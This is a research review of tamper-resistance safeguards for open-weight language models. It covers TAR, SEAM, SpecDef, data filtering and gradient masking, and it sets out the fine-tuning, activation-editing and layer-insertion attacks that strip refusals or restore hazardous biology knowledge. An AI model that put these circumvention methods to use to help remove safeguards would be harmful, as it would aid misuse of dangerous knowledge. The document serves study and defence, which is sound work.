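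Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the TAR model on the text it was meant to retain, which contained none of the dangerous material, largely restored its score on WMDP-Bio. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples did much the same to RepNoise. Training on text about something else should not bring back knowledge that a defence has really erased. Qi and colleagues therefore warn against describing such methods as "forgetting" or "unlearning", because the information may still be in the model.

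They also looked at why TAR worked when it did. In the attacks that failed, the model's error jumped sharply in the first few steps, and the resulting large changes to the weights may have broken the model. If so, TAR still had a version of the weakness that its designers had tried to remove by changing T. It would depend on the attacker's training starting badly, and would not protect against an adversary whose training starts smoothly.

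How researchers report such tests can hide this. The TAR paper reported an average over its attacks, of which there were 28 in the version Qi and colleagues examined. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one brings it to 65%. The average is 26.4%, which makes the safeguard look successful, but an adversary needs only the attack that works. Most of TAR's 28 attacks were also variations on the same approach with the same data.

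Qi and colleagues want narrower claims about such defences, without concluding that they are worthless. They give the example of a safe with a "TL-15" rating, which certifies that it will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. The TAR team seems to have moved in this direction. It claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the version of its paper that Qi and colleagues examined, but only hundreds in a later version, which thanks them for their comments.

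### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The two re-tested defences may have been unusually weak. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to test many models in the same way. They were responding to Casper and colleagues, who had noticed that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that even the best defences last only several hundred when other people test them.

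The researchers tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added a defence. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent a user who weakens a safeguard by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data in various forms, and one altered its internal activations while it ran. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most effective.

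The benchmark used two measures. The first is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, which a judge model gives to each answer for complying with a harmful request and for being specific and convincing. The second is accuracy on 560 difficult questions about general subjects. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy on these questions. This condition makes the benchmark a fairly direct test of premise 4, which requires that the adversary remove the safeguard and keep the ability. It also excludes attacks that leave the model too damaged to be of much use. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of one Qwen model ended with a model whose general accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%.

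For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 within the limit on lost accuracy. The attack that scored highest on 14 of the models was fine-tuning on harmful examples that also contained a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. It averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and a version that needs fewer computing resources averaged 0.81, so an adversary would gain little from the more elaborate method. The attack on internal activations had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability.

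The larger model did not resist harmful fine-tuning any better. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on 64 harmful examples, and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights.

In the worst case, TAR did best of the five defended models, lowering the highest score from 0.88 to 0.76. But its accuracy on the general questions was about 18% before anyone had tampered with it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most of it came from wrong answers. Since the judge gives credit for specific and convincing replies, part of TAR's advantage may reflect a less capable model. CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal activations for harmful and harmless requests apart, kept its general accuracy. It made almost no difference to malicious attacks,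 though it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models. On the two models that already had refusal training, four defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the score without a defence. Two others nearly destroyed the general ability of the Llama models, and the average still reached 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

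The results were more encouraging when the researchers weakened the attack to at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. They then tuned the defence's settings, as they had done for the attacks. A defence called Booster, which trains a model so that simulated steps of harmful training have less effect, cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the tuned defences scored 0.82 or higher.

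That contrast fits the distinction between the safety regime and the security regime. Fine-tuning a model for customer service on data that includes a few bad examples is a lot like the weakened attack, and a tuned defence may well keep the model safe. There is much less reason to expect it to stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

### When the adversary doesn't train at all

TAR and SEAM are both designed on the assumption that an adversary will train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, defeated both defences without any training, with success rates from 16% to 96% depending on the model, the defence and the set of harmful requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports substantial increases in harmful answers from three other models, also without training, including one with a self-destructive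 safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into pretraining.

The reason is easiest to see in SEAM, where following the gradient of the harmful error reduces the model's general ability. An adversary who never follows a gradient avoids this penalty. TAR likewise shapes how the model responds to a series of training steps. Both defences protect against learning, but the model had already learned the relevant material in pretraining, and the main obstacle to a useful answer was its disposition to refuse. In the toy model, the developer had made it hard for training to change g or raise c, but c was already 1 and the holder could set g to 0 without training.

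Kuo and colleagues tested the form of TAR that protects refusals, so their result may not apply to the form that restricts knowledge. The evidence on that form comes from Qi and colleagues' test with the chat format, in which the first TAR model recovered twenty points without any change to its weights. The second version passed the same test, so its restricted knowledge was at least harder to reach.

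Kuo and colleagues also found ordinary fine-tuning more effective against SEAM than SEAM's designers did. After harmful fine-tuning, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests, the SEAM version to 73.4% and the TAR version to 50.4%. They trained the SEAM version themselves, using a different model and different data from the designers', which may explain some of the difference. But a developer who adopted SEAM would also have to apply it to a new model.

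They then proposed a defence of their own. ART, as they call it, adds the change that had defeated the other defences to the training itself. At each step they make that change to a copy of the model, measure how readily the altered copy produces harmful answers, and adjust the original weights to make it worse at them. The idea is the same as TAR's, with a different attack in the loop. A developer can use ART alone or on top of another defence. On Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, it had these effects:

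| Defence already in the model | Harmful answers after the attack, without ART | The same, with ART | Harmless requests refused, without ART | The same, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The gains are real, but a model that gives harmful answers to half of harmful requests isn't safe, and two of the three versions started refusing many more harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 65% and did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR lowered the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the other attack, the best overall result in the comparison. A developer using this method would have to add each new kind of alteration to the training after somebody had discovered it, and couldn't add anything to copies that people had already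 downloaded. Kuo and colleagues expect that robust safety for open weights will require removing harmful knowledge as well as protecting refusals.

### What the failures establish

For safeguards that train a model not to use an ability it still has, premise 4 has held in every release that these researchers tested thoroughly. The changes cost little compared with pretraining, and the models kept most of their general ability. Most of the tests involved models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but the larger models tested were no harder to alter, and the Safety Gap results suggest that an adversary gains more by altering them. The harmfulness scores come from judge models that rate how helpful an answer sounds, so they don't show that anyone could carry out a harmful plan with the altered models.

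Future defences may hold up better than these, as the groups behind the existing ones worked with small budgets. SEAM's training took only 500 steps, and a company that spent a substantial part of its pretraining budget on tamper resistance might get further. Hossain and colleagues considerably improved results against a weak attack just by tuning the settings of existing defences.

A better reason for pessimism is that the failures seem to have a common cause. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed when Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals. Training on unrelated text restored knowledge that TAR had supposedly removed, and SEAM's model gave harmful answers without any further training. In each case, the adversary recovered something that the released model already contained. A future defence of the same kind would have this problem too, however well its designers trained it.

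That is still not a proof, because somebody may yet entangle an ability with a refusal so thoroughly that separating them takes a lot of effort. Rosati and colleagues have tried to prove limits for one class of defences, those that work by slowing an adversary's training.

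## Must any method that slows an attacker's training fail?

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps, so a developer might protect a model by making those steps ineffective. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues built a defence that does this without altering the model's outputs, and proved that an attacker with moderate resources can undo it. They conclude that slowing an attacker's training can't provide security. That conclusion is broader than their proof, which applies only to defences that slow training in one particular way.

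### Curvature and the size of a step

Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent, which moves each weight against the slope of the error. The size of each move is the slope times a small number called the learning rate.

Suppose the error depends on a single weight, x, and equals ½ × L × x². This is a bowl with its lowest point at 0. The slope is L × x, so with a learning rate of η, one step takes x to

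x − η × L × x = (1 − η × L) × x

L is the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as x changes. If L is 100, a learning rate of 0.01 takes x to 0 in one step. At 0.03, every step multiplies x by −2, so x jumps across the bowl and lands further from the bottom each time. At any learning rate above 2/L, x moves further from the bottom with every step.

Suppose the model has a second weight, y, with a curvature of 1, and the adversary needs to change y. The same learning rate applies to both weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, y covers 1% of its remaining distance with each step and takes about 230 steps to get 90% of the way. If the developer raises the curvature of x to 10,000, the adversary has to lower the learning rate to about 0.0001, and y takes about 23,000 steps to get equally far.

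A real model has curvature in an enormous number of directions, and the sharpest one limits the learning rate. Let L now be the greatest curvature anywhere, and d the distance from the released weights to the weights that the adversary is trying to reach. Gradient descent is then certain to reach a point where the slope is no greater than ε within this many steps:

(L × d)² / ε²

If the error is bowl-shaped near the starting point, a faster method due to Nesterov gets within ε of the lowest error in

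√(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1

steps. No method that uses only slopes can guarantee a better rate for all functions of this type. If L rises by a factor of 10,000, the number of steps rises by a factor of 100 million in the first formula and 100 in the second.

Rosati and colleagues present these formulas as the minimum number of steps an adversary needs, but their derivations show only that this many steps are enough. If the number is large, the adversary therefore has no guarantee of finishing quickly, but training may still be fast. The limit on the learning rate and the experiments are better evidence that high curvature hinders an adversary.

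The formulas also contain the distance d, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push it further away did not work well. A developer could also look for a dip in the error where training gets stuck, but such dips seem to be rare in large networks and are very hard to find, so curvature is the remaining option.

### Changing the slopes without changing the output

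A function-preserving change alters a model's weights but leaves every output the same. Take a model whose output is a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3. If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10, the output is still 6, because 20 × 0.3 = 6. But the slope of the output with respect to a, which equals b, falls from 3 to 0.3, and the slope with respect to b, which equals a, rises from 2 to 20.

Suppose an adversary wants an output of 7 and uses the error ½ × (7 − a × b)² with a learning rate of 0.05. In the original model, one step takes a to 2.15 and b to 3.1, and the output rises to about 6.7. In the rescaled model, the same step takes a to 20.015 and b to 1.3, and the output rises to 26. Rescaling has increased the sharpest curvature from about 12 to about 400, so the adversary has to use a learning rate about a thirtieth as large as the original model could have tolerated.

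The rescaling doesn't slow the adversary down in a model this small. With a learning rate of 0.0025, the rescaled model reaches an output of almost exactly 7 in one step, because changing b has become an efficient way to change the output. The rescaling slows the adversary down only if they also need to change other weights, like y above, which must then be trained at the same low learning rate. A function-preserving change can therefore speed training up or slow it down.

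### SpecDef

SpecDef, short for "spectral deformation", applies this idea to a language model. A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers that stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. If the matrix is a single number, such as a, its singular value is the size of that number.

Rosati and colleagues prove a link between singular values and curvature. If part of the model's curvature is a product of three matrices A, B and C, where B is a weight matrix, then

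sharpest curvature ≥ (a singular value of A) × (largest singular value of B) × (a singular value of C) × (two alignment factors)

The alignment factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches match those that the next one stretches. A developer can raise the curvature without limit by enlarging the singular values of B, unless another factor in the product is close to zero. In small networks with random weights, increasing the largest singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the average sharpest curvature from 7.8 to 580. The proof also assumes that the model is still far from having learned the adversary's task, because another source of curvature can dominate near the end of training.

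In most of the experiments, SpecDef picks five weight matrices at random and multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a factor α. It also adds a layer next to each matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. The developer does this once, before release, and it takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model with about 20 billion weights.

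The defence also relies on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below about 0.000001, because the changes to the weights are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough, any learning rate large enough for the model to learn will also break it.

### Ten earlier defences under the same attack

Before testing SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences. They fine-tuned each protected model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio and scored it on another 255. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with three runs at each. A run ended when the model scored above 60%, when it broke, or after 510 steps. They counted a model as broken if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

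Nine of the ten defences were versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion weights that other researchers had already trained and published. Most of these use unlearning to suppress biology knowledge in the finished model. The tenth was Deep Ignorance, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained separately on filtered data.

| Defence | Score before the attack | Final score at the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate |
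|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8% | 47.6% (at 0.00001) | 126 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10 |

All ten defences failed at the highest learning rate. At the lowest, seven of the nine Llama defences withstood 510 steps, and TAR barely changed. The defences therefore slowed training only for an attacker who chose the wrong learning rate. Deep Ignorance lasted longest. It also held out at the second-highest learning rate until the researchers varied the attack, after which it passed 60% in about 200 steps.

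Even the undefended model went from 48% to over 60% in ten steps, so part of every model's gain probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question. The Llama models' numbers can still be compared with each other, because those models all had the same training.

### How well SpecDef holds up

SpecDef barely affected the model's ordinary performance, as one would expect from a change that preserves outputs. Scores on four general tests changed by at most one percentage point, even at a strength of a billion.

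Rosati and colleagues then repeated the biology attack on the ELM model with SpecDef added. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a strength of 1,000, every run broke the model except one of the three at the lowest learning rate. At 2,500 and above, every run broke it, usually within about 15 steps.

SpecDef's results were less consistent when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers. For most learning rates, some runs survived at strengths up to 10,000, and it took a strength of one million to break all of them. The gpt-oss-20b tests used the same kind of harmful data but trained only a small set of added weights. The unprotected model gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time after 193 to 580 steps. SpecDef did not reliably stop this at a strength of 1,000, but at 10,000 it broke the model in every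 run.

If a developer sets SpecDef's strength too low, it can make an attack easier, as rescaling did in the two-number model. RepNoise alone held harmful answers to about 10% after 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate. When the researchers added SpecDef at a strength of 1,000, harmful answers passed 60% in 40 steps, and the model didn't break.

They also tried three training methods that take some account of curvature and should therefore work better against SpecDef. Muon was the most successful. At a SpecDef strength of 1,000, it raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60%, in fewer steps than it took on the unprotected model. At 100,000, it broke the model in every run.

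In all these tests, a broken model counts as a success for the defence. But an attacker who breaks a copy loses very little, because they still have the original file and can try again with other settings. The defence therefore succeeds only if no setting within the attacker's resources works. The tests covered a decent range of settings, but every test left SpecDef's changes in place.

SpecDef also makes a model much less useful to the people it is published for. It blocks fine-tuning on every subject, so nobody could adapt the model to a neglected language. Compressing the weights, which people often do to run a model on a smaller computer, destroyed the model. The researchers tested compression as a possible attack, but it would presumably destroy the model for an ordinary user as well.

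### Theorems 7 and 8

Rosati and colleagues asked whether any defence of this type could hold against an adversary who knows about it, and answered with two theorems.

Theorem 7 shows that, under certain assumptions, a developer can raise a model's curvature without limit only through its weight matrices. The theorem assumes that the network is made of weight matrices with a simple fixed rule after each, that the inputs have a maximum size, and that the slope and curvature of each fixed rule are never much greater than 1. The model's curvature is built from products of inputs, slopes of the fixed rules and weight matrices. Because the inputs and slopes are limited, only the weight matrices can push the product past any given level. The researchers argue that ordinary language models meet these conditions closely enough, and that an exception would need "a very exotic architecture".

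Theorem 8 gives the price of reversing the change. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and n the number of matrices. For any whole number k, an adversary can bring the largest singular value down to

M^(1/k), the k-th root of M

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, and the outputs stay the same. If M = 10,000 and k = 4, the largest singular value falls to 10, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. The price is at most three extra layers for each original one.

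This scaling favours the adversary. If the developer squares M to 100 million, the adversary gets back to 10 with k = 8, which means adding seven layers for each original one. Squaring the strength of the defence only doubles the k that the adversary needs, so k grows only with the logarithm of M.

The theorem guarantees smaller singular values, but only experiments show that training is then fast. With SpecDef on one layer of the Llama model, one extra layer was enough to restore training at a strength of 100,000, two at a million, and three at a billion. The model then scored above 60% on the biology questions in 30 to 130 steps.

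Reversing the change took more memory and time when SpecDef covered a whole model, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. In tests on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef roughly doubled the model's size. The adversary then had to multiply that size again by about 4 at a strength of 100,000 and by about 10 at 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the same multiples held for a model with 8 billion weights, the adversary would have to fine-tune a model with roughly 160 billion. Most individuals couldn't easily do that, but a well-funded group could.

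Even this may overstate the protection, because Theorem 8 gives an amount of resources that guarantees the adversary can succeed but doesn't rule out success with less. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that need fewer resources are unlikely, but they acknowledge that an adversary may be able to reverse SpecDef more directly, because they did not try to hide the changes it makes.

### Which defences the theorems leave out

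The paper's main text claims that any method which maximises an adversary's training time is open to this attack, but an appendix qualifies the claim. There, the researchers found that the singular values of the earlier defended models were almost the same as those of ordinary Llama. None of those defences works by raising the curvature, so there is no added curvature for the attack in Theorem 8 to reverse, and the researchers accept that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

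They suspect that the earlier defences do nearly the opposite, making the error almost flat in the directions that harmful training would take. The slopes are then so small that an adversary with a low learning rate makes hardly any progress. To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, at a strength of only 10. RepNoise had held the biology score to 46% over 510 steps, but after this change the model passed 60% in about 26 steps. GradDiff failed in about 196 steps. TAR did somewhat better, with an average score of 51% and at least one broken run. This is good evidence that the existing versions are fragile, but the experiment covers only particular models, and a future defence could create flatness that is harder to undo.

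The theorems also don't cover SEAM, since it doesn't depend on making harmful training slow. The researchers did not test it, partly because its designers had not published a model. The theorems also don't apply to a defence that slows training only on dangerous subjects. The paper considers only changes that affect all training, and suggests future work on linking particular singular values to particular kinds of data.

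Theorem 7 is also about unlimited curvature, and a developer may not need that much. A fixed rule with unusually high but limited curvature might slow an adversary enough to be useful. But anyone with the files can replace the rule as well as the weights, so a developer would still have to show that replacing it takes substantial resources.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a "cubic layer" after the model's last main layer to block the gradients that harmful training needs. An adapter then applies the inverse function, so the model's outputs stay the same. Theorem 7 does not cover this defence, because the slope of a cubic function has no maximum and the defence is meant to block gradients, not raise curvature. But it depends on both the layer and the adapter staying in place after release. Under premise 3, the holder can remove both, and the model would work just as well without them because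 they cancel each other out.

Because SpecDef leaves every output as it was, any wording of a request that got past the model's refusals before will still do so.

### Accidents and attackers

The theorems assume an adversary who knows what the developer did and sets out to reverse it, so Rosati and colleagues still recommend controlling curvature in the safety regime. They suggest it could protect refusals from accidental damage and stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that its training happens to reward.

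SpecDef itself is a crude way to do this, because it prevents accidents by preventing all fine-tuning. That suits a developer who wants people to use a model exactly as released, but a company that needs to adapt the model would choose a different model. A version that affected only harmful training would be far more useful.

For the security regime, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training speed to secure hardware and encryption. In their October 2026 paper on information and tamper resistance, they also make a more general argument based on function-preserving changes. An adversary can make such a change before training, and so can choose among many versions of a model that give the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues argue that any measurement that is the same for all these versions can't guarantee more resistance than the fastest-learning version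 has. This limit applies to measurements of how much a model knows about a dangerous subject.

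## Can a dangerous ability be left out of the weights?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't help an adversary if the model never learned the dangerous subject, which is the case c = 0 in the toy model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model with no knowledge of bomb-making, which is unlikely to be much use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. This is the strongest reply to the argument about public weights, because premise 4 assumes that the released files contain an ability for the safeguard to suppress. If they don't, the protection depends on how much data and computing power it takes to add the ability.

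### Hidden and missing knowledge

Most unlearning methods start from a model that already has the knowledge and train it to do badly on the subject. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal activations it used to. The later layers can't use the new activations, so the answers come out wrong. The knowledge may still be in the weights, so unlearning may not reach c = 0. Data filtering removes the text before training, so the model never learns from it.

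Ordinary tests don't distinguish circuit breaking from filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues compared them, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice form of WMDP-Bio and slightly higher scores on another form. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the circuit-breaking model's score quickly recovered, as TAR's had after training on harmless text, so the model had still held the knowledge.

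Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that this is to be expected, because pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately and does not store each one in a separate place where a developer could later remove it.

### The Deep Ignorance models

The best-known test of filtering is "Deep Ignorance", for which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models that differed only in which documents the researchers removed from the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained extra scientific text and worked questions.

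The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on the subjects WMDP-Bio covers. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and restore those it classified as harmless. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

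The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the final part, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The word search was deliberately crude. On a test set, it caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets.

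The researchers scored the models on the 868 questions that are hard to guess from the options alone, and also on a completion test. The completion test never shows the model the four options together, but measures which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Completion test | Average of four general tests |
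|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they still did somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because the options contained hints. Their general scores hardly changed, although the filter had discarded a lot of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

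These models were weak, though. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, while a similarly sized version of Llama 3.1 scores 72%. Filtering might have a larger effect, or larger side effects, on a model that would otherwise learn more.

In the 10,000-step attack described earlier, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers from the same collection the question-writers had used. The filtered models improved but still ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered model, whereas circuit breaking failed after a small fraction of the training.

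O'Brien and colleagues call this "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and don't expect filtering to survive an unlimited amount of good data. They concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but think data is the more serious obstacle for an attacker. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a dataset on how to make a real weapon would need rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible, but the papers in the WMDP datasets came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Much of the money went on expert selection and question-writing, and nobody has measured how well an attacker would do with a less carefully selected collection.

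Filtering looks much weaker in the February tests by Rosati and colleagues, the strongest of which took the same kind of model past 60% in 126 steps. But they trained the model on WMDP-Bio questions, not papers, so it may have learned the test's shortcuts instead of the biology. To check whether their filtered model was simply unused to exams, O'Brien and colleagues had trained it and the unfiltered one on about 99,000 other multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, which rules out unfamiliarity with the format but not tricks specific to WMDP-Bio. An adversary who wants a weapon needs the knowledge, so fine-tuning on papers is probably the more realistic attack.

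The researchers also had another model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the last part of training, hoping to make the subject harder to learn later. The false papers gave little extra protection and often raised the filtered models' scores, probably because text that sounds like biology helps a model guess what a right answer looks like, even when the text is wrong.

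### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, then tested models on the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was included.

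Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the adversary lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so a model that repeats it adds little. Their test questions fit that case, since they were meant to be easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract. A stronger model might do more with the text, such as reconcile several papers or work out why an experiment failed, and current models can take in far more than an abstract at once. The experiment didn't test how well a filtered model would do at those tasks.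 Filtering protects less when the adversary can easily find the information in a library or with a search engine.

The same weakness is useful in a hosted model. The developer can filter a subject out of the model and give trusted researchers access to a database on it, which the model reads when answering them. But anyone who downloads a model can attach any database they like to their copy.

### Filtering words instead of documents

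Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on English pages, but it learned some French because a few of those pages quoted French sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a page that contains a dangerous passage or discard the harmless text along with it.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They kept each document in the training data, but either prevented the models from learning from the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

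The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues found the reverse for refusals, where a larger model gave the adversary more help.

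The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model had learned at release, not how much more computing power an adversary would need to put the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford tested adversarial fine-tuning separately, and report that their filtering was ten times as robust to it as a leading unlearning method.

They also tested the common worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, and a refusal might discourage a casual user who would otherwise get a confident wrong answer.

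### Confining an ability and deleting it

Every filter misses some dangerous text, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing as a way to tolerate such mistakes. The developer keeps the dangerous text in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into a reserved set of weights, then deletes those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version called selective gradient masking, developed largely at Anthropic and its fellows programme.

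The developer first sorts the training text into three groups, which the method treats differently:

| Text | In the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled safe | The reserved weights count as zero | Only the other weights |
| Uncertain | All weights take part | All weights |

Let F stand for the reserved weights, R for the rest, and η for the learning rate. For dangerous text, the method works out the slope of the error for every weight as usual and then replaces the slopes for R with zero:

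F becomes F − η × (slope for F)

R becomes R − η × 0, so it stays the same

After training, the developer sets F to zero. The model still works because training on the safe text has trained R to work without F. The 2024 version blocked the learning signal at certain internal activations instead of at the weights. That interfered more with ordinary learning and let some of the dangerous text change weights outside the reserved set.

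A model with two weights shows why this can work even when the labeller misses some dangerous text. Its prediction is r + f, where f is the reserved weight. The dangerous fact is that the right output is 1, the error is ½ × (1 − r − f)², and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on three correctly labelled dangerous examples raises f to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while r stays at 0. The labeller misses the fourth dangerous example, so it updates both weights, but the prediction is only 0.125 below the target and each weight rises by 0.0625. After the developer deletes f, the model outputs 0.0625. A filter would have removed the first three examples but let the fourth through, which would have raised r from 0 to 0.5.

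The toy case depends on the missed example coming last. In real training the examples are mixed together, but Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled dangerous text still mostly changed the reserved weights. They also trained models on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the ability to remove. Less of the Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

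Their most realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, from which they tried to remove biology. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level on general subjects. They then fine-tuned the model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did, and compared the number of tokens this took with other methods:

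| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved weights gave about the same resistance as the stricter filter, with less damage to neighbouring subjects. The similar resistance makes sense if the best either method can produce is a model that never learned the subject. Training a model of this size on 92 million tokens takes only minutes on one high-end chip, so the ratios between the methods are more informative than the totals.

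The developer could also keep a copy with the reserved weights intact for people it trusts. This would be one of the controls outside the released weights.

### Distilling a model that has unlearned

Filtering and masking both require the developer to choose the dangerous subject before pretraining. A developer who already has a finished model can instead try applying unlearning to it, then distilling the result into a new model that starts from random weights.

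The toy model of ability and refusal shows why this might produce a model that lacks the knowledge instead of hiding it. A teacher with c = 1 and g = 1 outputs 0 on harmful requests. If a student starts with c = 0 and learns only to match those outputs, training does not push c up. The student copies the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, which still contain the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025. According to Rathi and Radford, the student could match a model trained only on harmless data. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. The developer also has to pay for a second training run from scratch, which for a large model would cost far more than any defence that modifies a finished one.

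### No information, one step

As the toy model showed, a model released with no trace of an ability can recover it in one training step. Rosati and colleagues prove this for both filtering and unlearning in their October 2026 paper.

They measure what a model contains by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For filtering, they measure it between the harmful dataset and the finished weights. It is zero if training never used the dataset or anything that depended on it. For unlearning, they measure it between the right answers to questions and the model's internal representation of those questions. Zero is a much stricter standard here than a low test score, because it means that nobody could use the representation to guess the answers any better than by knowing how common each answer is.

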